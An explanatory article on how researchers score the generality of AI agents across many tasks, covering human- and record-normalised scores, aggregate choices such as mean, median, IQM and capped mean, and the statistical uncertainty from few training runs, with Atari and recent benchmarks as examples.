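# Metrics for agent generality across large sets of tasks

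## What a generality score has to decide

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as one that plays a video game from the pixels on the screen or one that repairs faulty code. An agent's generality is the breadth of what it can do. A program that only plays chess can be scored with a single number, such as its share of wins, but an agent that can attempt thousands of tasks produces thousands of scores. Anyone who calls it general, or more general than another agent, has to combine those scores. Researchers have proposed many metrics for this, and two metrics can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

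Verbal definitions of generality are not enough to score it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes generality as an agent's ability to operate across different contexts and tasks, and notes a dispute over whether that ability comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2023 with two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 and proposed five. An agent at their second level has mastered a family of closely related tasks, such as board games. At the fourth level it handles most human cognitive domains, and at the fifth it handles all of them. Anyone using these levels to score agents must still decide what score counts as mastery, and whether a superb result in one domain makes up for failure in another.

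### Tasks, policies and returns

Most of the metrics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, which has a set of possible states and rules for how each action changes the state. A task is an environment together with a goal or reward rule and any co-players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines tasks this way for XLand, a simulated 3D space for training agents. Each XLand task combines a world (the terrain and starting positions), a game (a goal for every player) and the behaviour of the other players. Hide and seek against a skilled opponent is therefore a different task from hide and seek against one that stands still.

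A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An agent with memory can base its choice on everything it has observed so far, which lets it adapt.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one attempt at a task. An XLand attempt lasts 900 time steps, and the player receives 1 on each step when its goal holds and 0 otherwise, so the return is the number of successful steps. Many researchers also apply a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more than late ones. The return is then R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Because chance plays a part in most tasks, researchers use the expected return V(π, x), the average that policy π would collect over very many attempts at task x.

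A task distribution is the set of tasks on which someone may test the agent, with a probability or weight p(x) for each. The expected return over the whole distribution is the weighted sum:

V(π) = Σ p(x) · V(π, x)

Zero-shot testing measures an agent's performance on its first attempt at a task it did not see in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates it with Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates each level from a number. The agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game, and experimenters then score it on the full range of levels, nearly all of which are new to it.

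### Why raw returns cannot be averaged

The weighted sum treats a point as worth the same in every task, although its worth depends on how the task is scored. Atari console games, a common test suite for agents, have very different scoring scales. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note that each reward in Pong lies between −1 and +1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600.

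An average of raw scores gives more weight to games with larger scores. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the learning methods BASS and RAM scored 16 and 44 on Boxing, and 6,459 and 3,281 on H.E.R.O., an adventure game. BASS has the higher average across the two games, 3,237.5 to 1,662.5, although RAM did much better on Boxing. If BASS had scored 100 on Boxing, as two planning methods in the same paper did, its average would have risen by 42 points. A 1.3 per cent improvement on H.E.R.O. would have raised it by the same amount.

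Differences in reward scale between games affect learning as well as scoring. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on 57 Atari games at once. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and human play is 100, the network's median score was 59.7 per cent when every reward was clipped to the range from −1 to +1. With the original rewards it was 0.3 per cent, because games with large rewards dominated the updates. When they rescaled the learning targets separately for each game, the median rose to 110.7 per cent with clipped rewards and 107.0 per cent with the original ones. Clipping is also a crude remedy because, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, an agent with clipped rewards learns to collect many rewards instead of large ones, which may be a different way of playing.

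### The four choices

Anyone designing a generality score has to choose the tasks, the normaliser that makes their returns comparable, and the aggregate that turns many scores into one. They also have to choose whether to measure an agent's final skill or how fast it learns.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, consider the choice of tasks the most important decision in building a test suite, and they warn that designers often tilt suites towards particular agents. Weighting every task equally doesn't prevent bias. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) explains that a suite may contain many slight variants of one domain, which then outweighs the others. If a suite has ten near-identical mazes and one driving task, driving makes up one eleventh of an equally weighted score.

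*AI GameStore* (2026) defines its task distribution as all the games that people could conceivably design for people, each weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. This approach is principled because it ties the weights to something outside the laboratory. But nobody can list all these games, so testers have to sample them and argue about whether the sample is representative. The definition also leaves out tasks that nobody would do for fun, including much paid work.

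**Which normaliser.** The normaliser is the reference score by which testers divide a raw return, usually after they have subtracted a baseline. The most familiar version is the human-normalised score:

(agent score − random-play score) / (human score − random-play score)

An agent that plays at random gets a normalised score of 0, and one that matches the human gets 1. In the 2012 Atari results, random play earned 712 points on H.E.R.O. and the human, a beginner, earned 6,087, so BASS's 6,459 points give it a normalised score of 1.07. On Seaquest, a submarine game, random play earned 108 points and the human 156, so BASS's 665 points give it 11.6. BASS earned far more points on H.E.R.O., but its normalised score is much higher on Seaquest, as much because the human reference is weak as because BASS played well.

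The reference can also be a program. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 tasks, keeps the same formula but replaces the human with an "oracle", a script written to solve the specific task. A score of 1 on Agentick is therefore not equivalent to a score of 1 on a human-normalised benchmark. Agents can still score above 1, because some oracles play less than optimally on tasks that involve chance.

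Other designers take their reference scores or task weights from game theory, which matters most when an agent's result depends on its opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random among the three moves with equal probability.

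**Which aggregate.** Stooke and colleagues observe that an ordinary mean hides failures on any small part of a large task set. Normalising the scores does not fix this. An agent that scores 1 on 980 tasks and 0 on the other 20 still has a mean of 0.98. Scoring the agent by its worst task has the opposite problem, because one impossible task keeps every agent's score at zero and hides any progress.

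Some aggregates fall between those two and give more weight to the worst tasks, sometimes more than is apparent. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines tests in which agents try to make software run faster. One of them, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks and takes the harmonic mean of the speedup scores: the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score, with 0.001 as the lowest score allowed. A task with a score of 1 adds 1 to that sum, and a task with the lowest score adds 1,000. An agent that scored 1 on 497 tasks and 0.001 on the last would therefore get 0.33 overall. In real submissions, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the sum. The paper accepts that a benchmark may reasonably penalise such failures, but objects that the ranking does not show whether an agent is worse in general or failed badly on a few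 tasks. It also finds that the same submissions can rank in a different order on different benchmarks because the scoring rules differ.

Pareto dominance compares agents without reducing each one's performance to a single number. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every component of the comparison and better on at least one. Stooke and colleagues favour a rule of this type. They want a generally capable agent to fail catastrophically on as few tasks as possible and to be competent on as many as possible, and they prefer broad ability to narrow competence. They argue that these aims do not place all agents in one order. The drawback of the rule is that it leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

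**Finished skill or speed of learning.** *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) measures both. Agents based on language models play an unfamiliar game five times in a row, or ten times for harder games, and the benchmark divides each score by a reference score for that game. It reports the peak and mean to show skill, and the gain from early to late attempts and the trend per attempt to show learning. If one agent scores 0.8 five times and another scores 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their peaks are equal. The first has a mean of 0.8 and no upward trend, while the second has a mean of 0.4 and improves by 0.2 per attempt. The first agent is the better choice for someone who needs work done today. The second has given clearer evidence that it can learn, though it had that much room to improve only because it started at 0.

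*AI GameStore* proposes to compare machines with people by measuring how well a machine plays after the same amount of practice as a typical human player. A machine would get no credit for reaching human performance after a thousand times as much practice.

The word "agent" is also ambiguous. For years, researchers trained a new network for each Atari game and reported the scores together. Hessel and colleagues remark that in such work the learning algorithm is general, but each trained solution is not. An aggregate score doesn't show whether good results on 57 games came from one versatile network or 57 specialized ones.

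### Flattering the narrow and the weak

A metric overrates a narrow agent if very high scores on a few tasks can rank it above an agent that does solid work on many. It can also overrate a weak agent by rewarding a property, such as even scores across tasks, that an agent can have while achieving almost nothing on any of them.

Researchers do use a measure with the second fault. The generalisation gap is the expected return on the training tasks minus the expected return on the test tasks, and a small gap counts as good. The 2021 survey of zero-shot generalisation notes that a policy that acts at random is likely to have the ideal gap of 0, since it performs equally badly on both sets. According to the survey, the gap is still useful because someone deploying an algorithm in a new setting may prefer a slightly weaker one with a small gap, as its performance is less likely to drop from its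 training level. The survey recommends reporting the gap alongside test performance, never instead of it.

### Four agents

The table gives human-normalised scores for four invented agents on the same eight tasks.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
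| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Agent A is far better than the human reference on task 1, twice as good on task 2 and level with it on task 3, but no better than random play on the other five. B beats the human by a modest margin on five tasks and fails on three. C stays below the human score on all eight tasks but fails on none. D's scores are exactly as even as C's, but barely better than chance on every task. The scores measure only final skill, not how much practice each agent needed.

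C beats D on every task, so C Pareto-dominates D. In each of the other five pairs, both agents win at least one task, so Pareto dominance doesn't determine which of the four is the most general. A's score of 13 may reflect great skill or a weak human reference, and B's lead over A in the number of tasks would vanish if tasks 4 to 8 turned out to be five versions of the same game.

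## Scores measured against human players

The human-normalised score is one of the most widely used measures for agents that play many video games. It is (a − r) / (h − r), where a is the agent's average score on a game, r is that of random play and h is the human's. Researchers often multiply it by 100 and report it as a percentage. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report that Rainbow-IQN, an agent they built by combining two earlier ones, scored 7,385 points on the shooting game Space Invaders, compared with 136 for random play and 1,669 for the human reference. The agent's normalised score is therefore (7,385 − 136) / (1,669 − 136), or 4.73. This means it scored almost five times as many points above random play as the human did, though how impressive that is depends on how skilled the human was.

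### The tester of 2015

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DQN learns to play from screen pixels and the game score. They trained a separate network on each of 49 Atari games, using the same learning algorithm and settings, and compared the networks' scores with those of one professional games tester.

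The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester's average score over those episodes is h. The tester could not pause, save or reload a game, and played without sound because DQN received none. DQN's episodes were also limited to five minutes, but it had trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

The random player chose a new action ten times a second, since a person can't press the fire button much faster than that. When Mnih and colleagues raised the rate to 60 times a second, DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5 per cent in only six games, and DQN far outscored the human tester in all six.

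*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) counts a result as human-level if it reaches at least 75 per cent on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional human games tester scores 100. Its agent, DQN, did so on 29 of 49 Atari games. Other researchers adopted the threshold. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), for example, reports human-level scores on 33 of the same games, compared with DQN's 29.

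A count like this ignores how far each score is above or below the threshold. Of the four invented agents, A reaches the threshold on three tasks, B on five, and C and D on none. If Mnih and colleagues had set the threshold at 60 per cent, C would have counted as human-level on all eight tasks and ranked first.

### What the denominator does

The denominator, h − r, sets how many raw points equal one unit of normalized score. Changing it rescales all agents' scores on that game by the same factor, so it affects how much the game counts relative to the others but not which agent did better on it.

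Comparing agents with a weak human player inflates their scores. On Seaquest, the learning method BASS scored 11.6 relative to a beginner who had only 156 points. Relative to the 2015 tester, who had 42,055 points, the same result scores 0.014, about 800 times lower. On H.E.R.O., switching from the beginner to the tester lowers BASS's score from 1.07 to 0.18.

Normalised scores also become very large when the human barely beats random play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints the 2015 reference scores for a set of 26 games. In Boxing, random play earns 0.1 points and the human tester 12.1, so each extra point adds 0.083 to the normalised score, and a perfect 100 gives 8.3. In Pong, a perfect 21 gives only 1.18, so an agent that plays both games perfectly gets seven times as much credit for Boxing.

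For most Atari games, Toromanoff and colleagues list the world record alongside the scores from random play and the human tester. The last column below gives some of these records on the human-normalised scale.

| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | Record, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.3 | 14.6 | 21 | 1.2 |
| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest | 88 | 42,055 | 999,999 | 23.8 |
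| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 405 |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 45,817 |

A normalised score of 1 is close to the maximum in Pong. In Video Pinball, it means about 12 per cent more points than random play, and scores can rise almost without limit above that. DQN achieved its highest normalised score on Video Pinball.

Even the random baseline varies between studies. For the shooting game Assault, the 2015 references list a random-play score of 222 points, while Toromanoff and colleagues measured 284. The human tester's score is 742 in both lists, so the newer figure reduces the gap between human and random play from 520 points to 459 and raises a strong agent's normalised score by up to 13 per cent.

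These effects can reverse a ranking. Agent A's scores on the eight tasks add up to 16, and B's to 6. Suppose a better player replaces the human on task 1 and beats random play by ten times the margin. A's score on that task drops from 13 to 1.3, and its total falls to 4.3. B scores 0 on task 1, so its total stays at 6 and it overtakes A, although neither agent plays differently.

### The conditions of the test

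The agent's score, *a*, depends on the rules under which it plays. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers used many different rules for the Atari games and often compared results as if the rules were the same.

The original console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same game. To show how far an agent can exploit this, Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute, which replays the best sequence of actions it has found and occasionally tries a random change. It scored 6,909 points on Asterix and 1,432 on Space Invaders, about twice DQN's scores after the same amount of training. Those results are 0.81 and 0.85 on the tester's scale, so a program that had memorised its moves would count as human-level on both games.

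Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions". At every step, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute fell to 308 points on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, both less than 0.01 on the tester's scale. DQN went from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders. Sticky actions therefore reveal memorised play while having little effect on the scores of agents that respond to the screen.

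Random starts are a weaker remedy. Mnih and colleagues began each test game with a random number of steps in which DQN did nothing. Other researchers start the agent from positions that a person reached. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) uses 100 such positions and allows 30 minutes of play. Machado and colleagues object that after the start the game is as predictable as before, so a program like the Brute still does well. Starting from human positions also makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that enters a game of Pong late can no longer earn 21 points.

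Scores also depend on the time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that many later studies allowed agents 30 minutes per episode, while the human tester had five. On easy games such as Atlantis, an agent may never die, so it scores six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. If researchers then divide its score by the tester's five-minute result, the agent appears to have improved when it has only played for longer.

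Researchers also have to decide which version of the agent to score. Mnih and colleagues evaluated DQN at intervals during training and reported the best version's score. Machado and colleagues consider this misleading because an agent can play well for a while and then collapse, and because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. They recommend averaging the scores from the last 100 episodes before fixed points in training, so that a collapse lowers the reported score.

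None of these rules changes which behaviour earns points. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a person would regard as the aim of the game. In such games, matching a human's score is not evidence that the agent plays as the human does.

### Measuring against world records

Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester's score with the human world record, w, so the normalised score becomes (a − r) / (w − r). They found records for 58 of the 61 games they tested. They also adopted Machado and colleagues' recommendations and removed the usual time limit, because people had set the records over several hours. An episode could last up to 100 hours, but it ended if the agent went five minutes without a reward.

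Toromanoff and colleagues mainly tested Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to DQN. On the old scale, Rainbow's median was about 200 per cent, well above the human baseline, but the median of the world records was about 4,400 per cent. When they measured Rainbow against the records, its median fell to 4.20 per cent, and it fell further when they retrained the agent under the stricter rules.

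| Agent and rules | Time limit | Median, % of record scale | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, original results | 30 minutes | 4.20 | 2 |
| Rainbow, stricter rules | 5 minutes | 2.35 | 0 |
| Rainbow, stricter rules | 30 minutes | 2.61 | 1 |
| Rainbow, stricter rules | none | 2.83 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, stricter rules | none | 3.13 | 4 |

With the time limit held at 30 minutes, the change of rules lowered Rainbow's score by 1.59 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.8 points that separate DQN from Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Anyone comparing a new agent with an old one under different rules could therefore mistake the effect of the rules for years of progress. Toromanoff and colleagues did only one training run for most games, but repeated runs on 14 games varied by around 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The experiment can't separate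 the effects of sticky actions, the larger set of actions and the loss of information about lives, because it introduced all three together.

Rainbow-IQN scores 473 per cent on Space Invaders when measured against the human reference, but only 1.2 per cent when measured against the record. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same contrast for later agents, some of which average more than 10,000 per cent against the human reference but still fall far short of the records.

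World records also have drawbacks. A record is the best score that anyone has registered, so a competent player can score very low on a scale based on it. Toromanoff and colleagues label results below 10 per cent of the record scale "poor". If the records have a median of 4,400 per cent on the tester's scale, the tester has a median of about 2.3 per cent on theirs, which is also poor and close to Rainbow's result. Removing the time limit also favours machines, which don't tire. In three of the four games where Rainbow-IQN beat the record, it was still playing after 100 hours.

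The choice of human depends on the claim. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which compares agents in simulation and on physical hardware, allows either an average human or the best human as the reference. With an average human in the denominator, a score of 1 means human-level play, and with the best human, a score above 1 means superhuman play. The tester's scores can't support a claim of superhuman play, even for an agent that beats them on every game.

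*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) raises an objection that would still apply if scores were measured against stronger human players. It argues that a superhuman agent should surpass people in how efficiently it learns as well as in its final score. DQN had more than 450 times as much practice as the tester, but the normalised score doesn't reflect this difference. Comparing practice time is also imperfect, because people bring knowledge to a new game. Toromanoff and colleagues give the examples of climbing a ladder and avoiding a skull, which a person will try before the game has rewarded either.

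### Why researchers still use people

The main advantage of a human reference is that it makes scores easy to understand. A raw score of 900 points means nothing to someone who doesn't know the game, but a human-normalized score of 0.5 places the agent halfway between random play and a person whose preparation anyone can look up.

The reference also doesn't depend on the agents being compared. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* takes the 2015 scores as fixed values, so an agent's result doesn't change when other agents join or leave the comparison. A reference taken from another agent is less stable. When Toromanoff and colleagues measured Rainbow-IQN's progress, they put Rainbow's score in the denominator. Rainbow had done worse than random play on Skiing, which made the denominator negative, so they had to take its absolute value to keep an improvement from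 appearing as a decline.

Human play can also show whether a task is worth including. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) recommends having people play newly invented games to confirm that a person can learn them and to provide a baseline for machines. An agent's low score is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the game can be learned.

### Who the humans are now

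Several recent game suites still compare agents with people, but the kinds of people differ. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps AI models play visual games, describes the human studies behind AI GameStore, GameWorld and ARC-AGI-3. *Game2Player* (2026) reports a human study for its own suite, PlayerBench. The people recruited for *Learn2Play Bench* were students.

| Suite | Who played | Conditions | Human result used |
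|---|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online, average age 39 | Ten randomly assigned games each, two minutes per game | Median player, set to 100 |
| GameWorld | Two computer science graduate students | All 170 tasks, with 100 actions per task | One novice and one practised player |
| PlayerBench | 15 people recruited through advertisements | First attempts only, up to ten minutes each | Average over attempts, tasks and games |
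| Learn2Play Bench | 21 to 30 paid college students per game | Bonuses for the highest scores, no AI tools | Best player, best three and best five |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten members of the public per game | First encounter, no instructions | A middling player among those who finished the level |

An agent that scores 100 on AI GameStore has matched a typical adult who had two minutes with the game. This is a much lower standard than the tester's two hours of practice, and an agent could meet it on every game and still play worse than someone who had played for an evening. GameWorld reports novice and expert scores separately, which shows the effect of practice, but each level is represented by only one student, whose particular strengths and weaknesses affect the reference score.

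ARC-AGI-3 compares numbers of actions instead of points. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets its baseline for each level at the upper-median player among those who completed it, such as the third most efficient of four or five. Because the ranking excludes participants who failed the level, the baseline is more demanding than the word "median" suggests.

*Game2Player* reports human and agent results side by side instead of dividing one by the other. The human players made 69.4 per cent of the possible progress and fully succeeded on 51.8 per cent of tasks. A ratio would have hidden how difficult people found the games. For example, if random play made no progress, an agent that made 60 per cent of the possible progress would score 0.86 relative to the human players.

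*Learn2Play Bench* uses the human baseline closest to a record score. It selects its top players by the highest score each achieved, from up to 30 people with a financial incentive to try hard. Matching the best of them is harder than matching a typical student. The selection also favours players who had one lucky game, and Machado and colleagues distrust the best score an agent reaches in training for the same reason.

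## Means, medians and other summaries

After normalising the scores, a tester still has one number for every task and has to choose an aggregate. These are the common ones:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of tasks.
- The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, or the average of the middle two if the number of tasks is even.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of the scores. It leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
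- The capped mean counts every score above 1 as 1 and every score below 0 as 0, then takes the mean.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall below 1. A score of 0.6 contributes 0.4 and a score of 1 or more contributes nothing, so a smaller gap is better.
- The minimum is the lowest score.

The four invented agents come out as follows.

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Capped mean | Optimality gap | Minimum |
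|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A wins on the mean, C wins on the minimum, and B wins on everything else.

A performance profile keeps more detail than a mean or median. For every possible score τ, it gives the share of tasks on which the agent scores above τ.

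| Agent | Above 0 | Above 0.5 | Above 1 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| B | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | none |
| C | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | none | none |
| D | 8 of 8 | none | none | none |

If no score is negative, the area under the whole profile equals the mean, and the area between τ = 0 and τ = 1 equals the capped mean. A's profile shows that its high mean comes from a long, thin tail. The profiles don't give a full ranking, because every pair crosses except C's and D's.

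### What each summary leaves out

The mean uses every task but doesn't limit how much one task can contribute. Task 1 supplies 13 of A's 16 points. If A dropped to 0 on tasks 2 and 3, its mean would still be 1.625, more than twice B's.

The median here depends on only two scores. If B learned to match the human on the three tasks it fails, its median would stay at 1.2, so a researcher trying to raise the median has no reason to fix those failures.

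In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) because a single outlier can't dominate it, and because it uses half of the scores, while the median uses only one or two. But the IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, so it doesn't matter how badly an agent does on those tasks. B fails on three of eight tasks, and the IQM drops two of those failures.

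The capped mean and the optimality gap ignore everything above the cap. None of the four agents has a negative score, so the gap is 1 minus the capped mean, and both put B just ahead of C. Lowering the cap to 0.95 puts C first, because B's capped mean falls to 0.594 while C's stays at 0.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap over a range of caps when there is no good reason to prefer a particular one.

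The minimum depends only on an agent's worst task. It ranks D above A and B because D's lowest score is 0.05 and theirs is 0, even though D can do almost nothing.

D also does well on the probability of improvement, a pairwise measure that Agarwal and colleagues propose. It is the chance that one agent outscores another on a randomly chosen task. D outscores A on five tasks out of eight, so its probability of improvement over A is 0.625. The measure does not reflect the size of a win, and D wins each of those five tasks by 0.05.

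### Agent57 and the hardest games

By 2019, the best Atari agents averaged many times the human reference score, but they still failed on some of the same games as the agents of 2012. DeepMind built an agent to fix those failures. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes how it learns a family of 32 policies for each game. Some policies look for new situations, others pursue points, and a selection mechanism learns which to use.

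In a blog post also titled *Agent57*, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) use two imaginary agents on 20 tasks to explain their objection to averages. The first scores 500 per cent of the human reference on eight tasks, 200 per cent on four and 0 on the other eight. The second scores 150 per cent on all 20. The first has the higher mean, 240 to 150, and the higher median, 200 to 150, but it reaches human level on only 12 tasks. Its IQM would also be higher, 230 to 150. The capped mean reverses the order, with 60 per cent for the first agent and 100 for the second.

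Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues adopted the capped mean because it emphasises games where an agent is still below the human reference. They also reported low percentiles. The 5th percentile is the score an agent exceeds on about 95 per cent of the games, and the blog post argues that it becomes more informative about generality as the number of tasks grows. The table gives their results on 57 games for Agent57; R2D2, an earlier agent on which it builds; and MuZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it.

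| Human-normalised score, % | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766 | 4,622 | 5,662 |
| Median | 1,933 | 1,936 | 2,382 |
| Capped mean | 100.0 | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| 10th percentile | 184 | 115 | 76 |
| 5th percentile | 117 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 52 | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median and the lowest capped mean. It scored 27,469 per cent on Beam Rider, which adds 482 percentage points to its mean, and did no better than random play on Venture. An agent's capped mean and its number of games above the reference together give its average score on the remaining games. MuZero averaged about 4 per cent on its remaining six, and R2D2 about 35 per cent on its remaining five.

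With 57 games, the 5th percentile falls at about the third- or fourth-worst score, so an agent could score zero on two games without lowering it. The capped mean cannot rise above 100, so an agent that scored 101 per cent on every game would get the same mark as one that scored far higher. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that MuZero's results show how much higher Agent57's average could go. One of their variants, R2D2 with the selection mechanism added, beat Agent57 on both mean and median but surpassed the human reference on only 54 games.

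None of these summaries shows how much training an agent needed. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion frames to pass it on Skiing. Its reported scores, averaged over six runs, are the best it reached during training. Machado and colleagues had already criticised the practice of reporting best scores.

### How few runs distort the result

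A learning algorithm gives different results each time researchers train it, because chance affects the network's starting values, the actions it tries and often the task itself. These differences can be very large. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's score on Berzerk after 90 billion frames as 31,565, plus or minus 34,278.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this matters on Atari 100k, a test of how well an algorithm learns 26 games from two to three hours of play on each. Most published results came from three or five training runs per game, but the team trained five published algorithms, and a variant of one, 100 times on every game. They drew small sets of runs at random from the 100, computed the median for each set, and repeated this 100,000 times to see how much chance could have shifted a published median.

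Several published medians turned out to be far too high or too low. The algorithm OTR was reported to outperform DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. With five runs, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement of SPR over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so SPR could have been worse. It took 50 to 100 runs to make the uncertainty in the median acceptably small, which is too many for most laboratories. The whole study used between 2,400 and 3,600 days of processor time.

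Noise also biases the median. Suppose an agent always scores 0 on one task and, on each of two others, scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its true averages are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so their median is 0.5. In a single run, the median is 1 only if the agent scores 1 on both uncertain tasks, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected median is 0.25. Agarwal and colleagues found that SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed by 0.03 from its expected median with 100, which is more than a third of its advantage over one version of DrQ. The IQM had far less bias and needed fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

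Scoring rules caused errors as large as those from chance. The paper on CURL, another of the five, reported the algorithm's best result from ten evaluations during training and presented DER as weaker. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

### Bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing an interval instead of a single number, and they calculate it with a stratified bootstrap. If an algorithm has ten runs on each of 26 games, the bootstrap draws ten scores at random with replacement from each game's ten, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the IQM of all 260 drawn scores and repeats the process, typically 50,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the resulting IQMs. The bootstrap is called stratified because it draws separately for each game, which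 keeps every game's weight the same.

The method treats the observed runs as representative of all possible runs, but three runs seldom are. Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals against a set of 200 runs and found that they were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, tested bootstrap intervals under several ways of weighting tasks and concluded that they need at least 100 runs for each pair of algorithm and task. Under one weighting, the intervals were valid with just over ten runs but too wide to separate the algorithms.

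In the simulation benchmark *CRAX* (2026), the 95 per cent interval narrowed quickly as runs were added. Averaged over eight tasks, it was about ±90 per cent of the mean score with two runs, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar scores.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an interval for the IQM shrinks as researchers add runs, however much the runs differ. A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that an algorithm is dependable. They trained PPO, a standard algorithm, 100 times to swing up a pendulum, and about 30 per cent of the runs failed. Someone who can train only one agent needs to know that failure rate, so Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles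 of the runs on each task.

The usual bootstrap treats the set of tasks as fixed. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, the confidence intervals became much wider, because an agent's score depends heavily on which games are in the suite.

### What agent papers do now

In reinforcement learning, the recommendations of 2021 have become common practice. Tanaka and Mahmood describe the bootstrap interval for the IQM as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, calls it the "community accepted way" to get statistically significant results. The number of runs has not grown as much. *CIG* used five, and *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on learning from prior data, used ten.

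Most papers on agents built from language models don't follow the recommendations. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, report that most researchers run such an agent once per task and publish the share of tasks it solved. Repeating a run means having the same trained model attempt the task again, which is much cheaper than retraining an Atari agent. It can still be expensive, which *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark of work on scientific databases, attributes to long sequences of actions, external software and paid access to models. *FlyAOC* computes its intervals by resampling the test examples, so they don't show how much a repeated run would differ. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on improving agent benchmarks, answers "No" on its publication checklist when asked whether it reports suitable error bars.

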